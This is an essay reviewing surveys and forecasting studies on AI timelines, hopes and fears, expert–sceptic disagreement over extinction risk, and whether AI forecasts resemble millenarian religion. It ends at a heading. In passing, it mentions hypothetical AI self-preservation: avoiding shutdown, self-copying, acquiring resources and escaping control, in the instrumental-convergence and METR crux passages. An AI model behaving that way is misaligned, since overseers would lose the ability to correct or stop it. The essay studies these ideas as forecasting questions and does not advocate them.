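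The researchers listed eight tasks, from everyday email to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anybody used it that way. They also asked about people's own work, and used an economic model to calculate the growth rate each person's answers implied.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
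| Share of their own work AI could do by 2030 (average, people with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The public sample had 10,980 people, and the staff sample had 1,334 people from every department. Park explains that the polling firm Morning Consult recruited the public from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Weighting can't add adults who don't use the internet. The public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff couldn't answer "don't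 know", though they could skip a question.

Public opinion may also be changing quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. That is a larger rise than chance would normally produce in samples of this size.

There is a good case that staff know something the public doesn't. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. It also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Staff who have watched this happen have reason to expect more of it, but a company that has built its work around AI may be a poor guide to how quickly other workplaces will change.

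Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among staff and the public. They take this to mean that the two groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories about the labour market.

Selection is just as plausible, though. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who expect little from AI would rarely apply to work there, and employees stand to gain if the company's products succeed.

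The groups agree about what AI can do now and disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. This is some evidence that the gap isn't simply due to public ignorance of current AI. Staff may have formed their expectations about the pace through experience, or they may have joined because they already held them. Asking applicants for their forecasts before they are hired, and again a year later, would show how much of the gap was there from the start.

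### Good or bad

Many people who expect transformative AI soon are afraid of what will happen, so we can't tell from people's timelines who expects it to go well. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted a positive effect.

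One explanation for the experts' optimism is that people who like AI go to work on it. That is probably not the full explanation, because the institute chose the superforecasters for their forecasting record, and they were at least as hopeful as the experts. It is less clear whether they were more hopeful, because the panel has only about 60 superforecasters and the margin of error on their figure is about 12 points either way.

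The public expected the slowest progress and was the least hopeful about AI's benefits. Its median date for AI that can reliably do eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. It is slightly surprising that the groups with earlier dates were more optimistic, since the AI Futures Project combines early dates with pessimism. The same pattern may not hold among individuals within each group.

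Experts and the public disagreed most about thinking skills. Among experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. For making difficult decisions, the figures were 58.3% and 36.9%, and slightly more of the public (39%) expected people to get worse than better. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships. Fewer superforecasters (50.9%) thought so.

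Other surveys have found the public even more pessimistic. In Elon University's *Poll*, more American adults expected AI to do harm than good to each of 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence, over the next ten years. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, discussed Pew's surveys in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The write-up describes a "night and day" gap between the public and AI insiders. People were willing to use AI for daily chores, but they worried that it would weaken human abilities and that nobody could control it.

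In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are rather crude labels for these researchers. Most of them (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The researchers also disagreed about what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 35% choosing a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

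Changes over time are the best evidence that predictions of when human-level AI will arrive and whether it will go well have different causes. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' predicted date for human-level performance on every task hardly changed, but their median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Over the next year, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier, yet the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the changes that year.

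### Hope and worry among the public

In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI, recruiting them through the polling company YouGov and weighting the answers to match the census. Most questions did not heavily divide people by party, region or education, according to the passages quoted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Public Record survey*.

There is at least one exception. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that 64% of respondents worried that AI would eliminate jobs, and that this worry grew with education. That makes sense if AI is best at the kind of office work that graduates do. Anthropic separately found that the quarter of respondents whose jobs were most exposed to AI said it threatened their work three times as often as the least exposed quarter. Respondents early in their careers were also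 much more likely to worry.

People who worry about their jobs may be reasoning well about their own prospects, and they don't necessarily have a view about extinction or the singularity, so it would be a mistake to count them all as pessimists about transformative AI.

People who use AI a lot seem to be more hopeful about it. *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a survey of about 9,700 users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The heaviest users were the most optimistic, and many felt that their value was rising. Using AI may make people hopeful, but hopeful people may also use it more, and people who disliked it had probably stopped using it before the survey.

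New workers don't fit the pattern, because they gave AI the largest share of their daily tasks and were also the most anxious about being replaced. Experienced workers may see AI as a way to do more, while beginners may see it doing the tasks they would usually learn on. Expectations about the pace of improvement were very similar across experience levels, industries and regions, so in this group too, people could agree about speed and still feel very differently about how it would affect them.

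The mixed feelings found among AI researchers also appear in a much larger set of interviews. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. The same people usually expressed both, rather than dividing into a hopeful camp and a fearful one. One lawyer in Israel, for example, used AI to review contracts and save time, but feared losing the ability to read without it.

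## Worldviews behind the disagreement over risk

People disagree widely about how likely AI is to kill everyone. One explanation is that they have different *worldviews*, meaning the starting assumptions and standards of argument that a person brings to many questions. For example, someone might assume that the world usually changes slowly, or distrust any long theoretical argument. If worldviews matter, people's answers on unrelated subjects should tend to correlate, and people with different worldviews should sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same news.

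### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They deliberated in four stages and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) describes the reasoning behind the design: the experts had knowledge and the superforecasters had a record of good predictions, so after enough discussion they ought to converge on good forecasts.

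They didn't converge. The figures below are medians for 2100, and "catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The last two rows give the answers of AI experts in particular, whose estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Yet the two groups often agreed about AI in the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, both of which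 proved too late.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. These subjects have little in common technically, so the pattern could come from a general belief about how fragile the world is, or from a habit of giving large numbers for any unlikely event.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quoted under the announcement. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The reader suggested giving everyone a personality test, which would be an easy way to check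 this.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some participants blamed the format. One remembered being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting over a week for feedback. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

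The institute had already tried again in April and May 2023, two months before Alexander wrote this, with fewer people and only one subject. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

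They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other side, they sought 11 people who put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of work on AI risk and also paid for this project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. The recommendations make it hard to argue that the worried side had poor representatives, but they also mean that a funder with a known interest in the subject helped choose them.

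For eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population under one million, or its economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting a sixth rise that only corrected a typing error.

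The wording about extinction and permanent collapse doesn't explain the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' median estimates were 1% and 32%, so their disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people would survive.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants wrote that the sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theory. The sceptics had listed much the same points. The sceptics could explain why aligning AI might be difficult, and they understood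 *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

The sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. If they had been sceptical only because they hadn't encountered the arguments, their estimates should have changed by more than 0.02 percentage points.

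Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, which seems about right. A person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it compelling, and some participants said that the other side had misunderstood them. The sceptics had also already taken part in the tournament, so choosing people whose forecasts there were below 1% may have selected those who were hardest to persuade.

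Adversarial collaborations on subjects other than AI have also led to small changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who took part in such projects. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### Scoring a crux

The groups may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 should bring their estimates closer together. To test this, participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimate of the long-run risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising few dozen.

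A useful crux must be reasonably likely to happen and must change people's risk estimates substantially if it does. For instance, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the median sceptic gave that only a 0.25% chance, so sceptics would learn very little from waiting to see whether it happens.

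An example from the report shows how the scoring works. A participant puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25%. She gives some crux a 20% chance of happening, and says her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it did. That fixes her estimate if it doesn't happen, because the two must average out to what she believes now:

(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 ≈ 29.7%.

If they averaged to anything else, she would expect to change her mind in a particular direction, and should do so now.

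Learning the answer would move her estimate by 18.8 points with a probability of 20%, and by 4.7 points with a probability of 80%. That is an average move of 7.5 points, which sounds like a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic score, however, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published figures match a standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p,

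H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. At 25%, her uncertainty is 0.811. It would fall to 0.335 if the crux happened and rise to 0.878 if it didn't, so she should expect

0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 ≈ 0.769.

Resolving the crux would remove 0.042 of her original 0.811, or about 5%. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

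Few cruxes scored higher than this. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each person's most informative question had a median value of 5.3% of the crystal ball's for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. A question could be informative for both sides without bringing them closer together, so they separately calculated how far each one would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

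The best shared crux was about METR, the group that tests AI systems. Would METR, or a similar group, conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory? The pair with the median result were a sceptic with the alias Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, at 22.9%. If the answer was yes, Yael would go up to 30.5%, Blake would barely move, and the gap would widen from 22.7 points to 30.3. If it was no, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their forecasts for the crux gives a 22.2% chance of a yes, so the gap they should expect is

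0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure, their disagreement would shrink by 5.35%.

So the best shared crux would close about a twentieth of the gap, mostly because the worried group would lower its estimates if nothing alarming turned up. The sceptics had little room to predict a much larger change in their own estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% already equals 0.1%.

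Several popular topics of debate had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, including whether AI would help push US economic growth above 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before release. Global growth above 15% in some year before 2070 mattered more, but ten participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived.

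These scores rely on people knowing how they would react to events, which is doubtful. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but some lowered their forecasts that same spring because of policy attention. The answers could also change with more thought. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant's risk estimate rose to 37% if AIs killed growing numbers of people in two events. In forecasts that took about an hour, it fell to 17% under the same condition. No one forecast what they would believe if several cruxes happened together, so the groups could be closer together by 2030 than the single-question scores suggest.

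### Whose change of mind would count

Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was about people like themselves. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's own estimate would rise to 1%. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their own estimates of the risk had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Otherwise, it would rise to about 32%.

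The alignment researchers' change of mind would make no difference to the median sceptic. Concerned participants would learn a little if superforecasters became more worried, but much less than the sceptics would. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of good new evidence than that they would just copy their friends.

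The disagreement is still hard to resolve. The question of whether alignment researchers will halve their estimates would be expected to widen the gap for the median pair by about 10%, more than any other question. Most likely they won't, which would make the concerned person slightly more worried and leave the sceptic's view unchanged.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer over longer periods. A participant suggested a survey about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median answers were:

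| Chance that AI causes at least one of these | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Because these are medians, the first three rows needn't add up to the last.)

Both groups also thought that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that was better than people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

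Sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. They thought the last few per cent of tasks might include many important ones, as they have with self-driving cars. Robots might also lag far behind software, leaving even a highly capable AI with little direct control over the physical world. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave a 4% chance.

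"Sceptic" is therefore a slightly misleading name for people who see a 30% chance of AI eventually doing terrible harm. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the two groups agree less than their 30% and 40% estimates suggest, because the list of outcomes mixes extinction with much milder ones. The sceptics' median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, and the other group's was 12%. The sceptics gave a slightly higher chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being, at 4% against 2%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the long-range numbers are perhaps best read as statements of attitude.

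### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues' remaining explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technology takes years to spread, people react to dangers as they appear, and confident predictions of upheaval have a poor track record. On this view, human extinction within 80 years is an extraordinary claim.

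The concerned participants tended to start from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. As humans spread across the continents, many of the large mammals there died out, often without anyone intending it. Given this history, the extraordinary claim to these participants was that people will live safely alongside much smarter machines.

Neither comparison fits very well. People design and train AI systems and test them before release, but mammoths did none of this with humans. Someone who always predicts slow change will be right in almost every year but badly wrong in the few that matter most. The forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class, and forecasters have no agreed method for choosing one.

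The groups also disagreed about long chains of argument. Sceptics argued that for AI to kill everyone, people must build a superintelligence, it must have harmful goals, it must escape control, and it must then succeed in a very difficult task. If there are five such steps and each has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Concerned participants applied the same arithmetic to survival, which they thought required a series of things to go right. Five steps at 50% each would then leave about a 3% chance of surviving.

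One participant called these habits "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. The multiplication is valid in both cases if each 50% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Whether a person arrives at 3% or 97% depends on which outcome they treat as normal and which they think needs explaining.

Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theory. Several sceptics accepted that instrumental convergence was possible, but wanted to see it happen in real systems before giving it much weight. This fits with the METR question being the best shared crux, since it would be resolved by a demonstration rather than a theoretical argument.

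This explanation has the least direct evidence of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred people's worldviews from what they wrote rather than measuring them, partly because nothing else the researchers tried had explained most of the gap. They also mention training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. A stronger test would give the same people forecasting questions from other fields, such as medicine or trade. If worldviews matter, people who trust theory over precedent on AI should do the same in those fields.

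### Tools and agents

Few AI specialists have spent 80 hours on the subject, so their scepticism might still come from not knowing the arguments. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Field found two clusters of beliefs and describes them as worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about disaster. The correlations between people's answers don't show that experts fall into two camps, because a smooth range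 of opinion from one extreme to the other would produce the same correlations. Most of the experts (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew more were less likely to hold the tool view. Of the people familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

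Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the correlations are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. There were only about ten of them, but their views were distinct enough that they could account for a fair part of the pattern. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to.

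Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, including a summary of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario, and a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Respondents read for only a few minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of studying the arguments properly. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence, and its sceptics learned the arguments but did not accept the conclusion.

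### AI as a normal technology

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent most of their time responding to someone else's argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out an alternative of their own in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will build up over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that the effects will be minor.

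Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change the way they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people there will rightly demand evidence that a system is safe.

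They also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could far surpass humans. They care more about power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and point out that people have gained it throughout history by using tools. In their view, people will use AI in the same way, and more and more jobs will consist of directing and checking it. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their main fears are accidents, misuse and growing inequality, and they would rather make society better at absorbing shocks than restrict powerful AI to a few organisations.

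Narayanan and Kapoor openly present all this as a worldview, with its own vocabulary, methods and interpretation of the present. They put little faith in probabilities for unprecedented events. A superforecaster might tell a worried researcher that 25% is far too high and 0.1% is about right, but Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether either number means much.

Believers in an intelligence explosion would reply that AI might speed up its own adoption, because it could help redesign a factory and electric motors couldn't. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start, so adoption wouldn't have to wait for old ones to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the old patterns will hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise, which is close to the sceptics' starting point. An impressive benchmark score or a new proof wouldn't count heavily against their view, because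 they allow for fast progress in methods. They would find it much harder to explain hospitals and courts handing important decisions to AI within a couple of years and getting good results.

The distinction between what AI can do and what follows from it also matters for economic forecasts, where, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found, experts disagree more about the second. An invented example shows how one can separate the two. Suppose that Anna gives highly capable AI a 40% chance by some date and expects 3% annual growth if it comes. Ben gives it 60% and expects 8% growth. Both expect 2% growth without it. Their overall forecasts are

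Anna: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 2% = 2.4%

Ben: 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 2% = 5.6%.

Anna's forecast would rise only to 2.6% if she adopted Ben's view of AI progress and kept her own economics, while it would rise to 4.4% if she adopted his economics and kept her own view of progress. Faster progress in AI would therefore do little to bring her closer to Ben, but growth figures from industries that had already adopted AI might bring her closer.

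## Whether these expectations are millenarian

AI worldviews are often explained as religious beliefs in technical language. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports a conversation in which Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who came up with the Maes-Garreau law, saw some truth in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Kelly said people expect AI to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me".

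Scholars of religion use the term *millenarianism* (or *millennialism*) for the expectation of an imminent and complete transformation of the world. They define it in several ways, and whether AI forecasts qualify depends a good deal on the definition.

### What counts as millenarian

The word comes from the Latin for a thousand. In the Book of Revelation, an angel locks Satan away for a thousand years while the martyrs come back to life and reign with Christ. Historians and anthropologists later applied the term to many other movements, and most of them start from a definition by Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval Christian uprisings. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, quotes it in full. Millenarians, according to Cohn, expect a salvation that is:

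- collective, because the faithful enjoy it as a group
- this-worldly, because it happens on earth and not in heaven
- imminent, because it will come both soon and suddenly
- total, because it brings perfection and not just an improvement
- miraculous, because supernatural agents bring it about

These are all marks of a salvation. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and nothing after that, doesn't expect a salvation at all.

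Some scholars define millenarianism without requiring the supernatural. The sociologist Yonina Talmon, quoted in CDAMM's *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, defined millenarian movements by their hope for "imminent, total, ultimate, this-worldly, collective salvation". Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions, allows the salvation to be heavenly as well as earthly. She replaces "supernatural" with "superhuman" because, as the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* explains, some modern groups expect beings in flying saucers to save them and believe this will happen according to natural laws.

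Wessinger also divides millenarians into two types. *Catastrophic* millennialists think that the world is getting worse and that a superhuman agent will destroy it and create a better one. *Progressive* millennialists think that the world is improving and that people can perfect it by following a superhuman plan. Wessinger developed the second category while studying Annie Besant, a British socialist who joined a spiritual movement called the Theosophical Society and predicted that a "World-Teacher" would soon lead humanity into a new civilisation.

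Wessinger's "progressive" category includes both Mao's Great Leap Forward, during which about thirty million people starved, and a Korean movement that hopes to reach a perfect Confucian society gradually by teaching children etiquette, so the term doesn't imply slow or peaceful change. Scholars of religion have therefore had to separate how fast believers expect change to come from whether they expect it to be good or bad, as people who study AI forecasts do.

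Millenarianism is easy to confuse with related ideas. Svenungsson's *Millenarianism* treats it as a branch of *apocalypticism*, the belief that history follows a fixed course, that the present age is about to end in a crisis, and that good will then defeat evil. Millenarians also expect a period of peace on earth. A *utopian*, by contrast, may describe a perfect society without predicting that it will ever exist. An engineer who warns that a dam will burst predicts a disaster, but not the end of the world or a better world afterwards.

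CDAMM's entry on AI uses "millenarianism" more loosely, for any sudden change that people expect to perfect or destroy humanity. This definition would cover most of the forecasts in dispute, but also an astronomer's warning about a large asteroid.

### The case for the comparison

Writers who compare AI forecasts with religion may be claiming that the two have the same form, that one descends from the other, or that both meet the same psychological needs. Comparing texts can show a similarity of form, but showing descent requires a record of who influenced whom, and showing that both meet the same needs requires studying the believers.

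In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in detail that popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil resemble ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the ancient texts, evil powers make good people suffer, and God is about to defeat those powers and establish a perfect kingdom. Because sin has tainted human beings in these texts, they will need glorified new bodies to live there.

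Moravec and Kurzweil see the body's limits as the problem. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. But the two predict that evolution, now working through technology, will soon produce machines far more intelligent than people, and that people will then copy their minds into machines and live forever. In their view, these minds will, with enough computing power, simulate the dead so accurately that the dead will in effect live again. Eventually the minds will spread through space and turn the universe into an enormous thinking computer.

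Much of the religion Geraci finds in these books is explicit. Kurzweil calls the work a "spiritual quest" and has written about the need for a new religion. But the likeness has limits. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci places in the same group, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. CDAMM also points out that the ancient writers thought the present world was evil, while the AI writers think it is only ignorant and inadequate. This difference is important because ignorance doesn't deserve punishment.

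Some people had millenarian hopes for technology before AI became a popular subject. CDAMM draws on John Bozeman, who described "technological millenarianism" in the United States in 1997 and counted eugenics as a millennial movement. At the Oneida Community, a nineteenth-century religious commune, John Humphrey Noyes matched couples for their physical and spiritual qualities to breed better human beings. Bozeman also included people who have their bodies frozen after death in the hope that doctors in a healthier and richer age will revive them.

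The sociologist James Hughes is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he argues, as a warning to his own side, that people who talk about technological utopias and apocalypses share the biases of earlier millenarians. They may overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe, or become fatalistic about reducing it. Hughes wants them to notice these biases so that they can judge the real risks better.

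More recent work concentrates on people who run AI companies or comment on them. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) examines posts, interviews and books by public figures including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It argues that such people unintentionally repeat patterns from the biblical prophets, and calls this repetition "prophetic memory". Harari, for example, warns that AI might put out "the light of consciousness" and leave the universe in darkness. The paper compares this with Jeremiah's vision of an earth in chaos under heavens without light.

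Some of their other examples are weak. They treat Altman's use of "I think" and "we'll see" about the next few years as a form of prophetic vision. They admit that this may seem commonplace, but argue that it matters who is speaking. When Harari denies being a prophet, they compare him with Amos, who also denied it. If both accepting the role and refusing it count as evidence, it is hard to imagine what a public figure could say about the future that would count against the theory. It would help to have a comparison group, such as finance ministers, who also describe the present, warn about the future and tell people what to do. Nobody has checked whether their language is less biblical.

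*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) sets out a millenarian story in six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI, but only by combining the beliefs of different people. The imperfect body and the coming utopia come mostly from optimists, and the threat of extinction mostly from pessimists. A few people come close to telling the full story. Altman, for example, wrote in 2022 that people could cure all diseases and colonise space, and the next year he signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

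### Five forecasts and Cohn's marks

Testing individual forecasts avoids this problem. The five below range from the singularity to gradual change.

Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. In an interview that Lagerkvist and colleagues quote, he said the time left looked "more like five years than 50 years", and might be two or ten. *AI 2027* has one ending in which AI kills almost everyone and another in which people keep control and become very rich.

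In the fourth forecast, which is invented, an economist predicts that AI will soon do most work and raise the world economy's growth from 3% a year to 30%. Output would then double about every 2.6 years instead of every 23, and would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. According to CDAMM, he expected bottlenecks and diminishing returns to keep progress roughly linear, and thought AI would be part of civilisation's gradual development, as writing was.

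| | A salvation? | For the faithful as a group? | On earth? | Soon and sudden? | Total? | Supernatural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's singularity | yes | no | partly | sudden, less clearly soon | yes | no |
| Yudkowsky's extinction argument | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *AI 2027* | in one ending | no | yes | yes | nearly | no |
| The economist's growth forecast | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
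| Chollet's gradual change | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

No forecast has all the features Cohn lists. Kurzweil's comes closest, and it would probably meet Talmon's definition if "collective" can mean everyone and a physical computer counts as part of this world. Yudkowsky expects an end as complete as any in Revelation, but with no kingdom after it. The economist expects a world that is much richer but not perfect, since people would still fall ill, quarrel and die. Several of these judgments are debatable.

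### Who is saved

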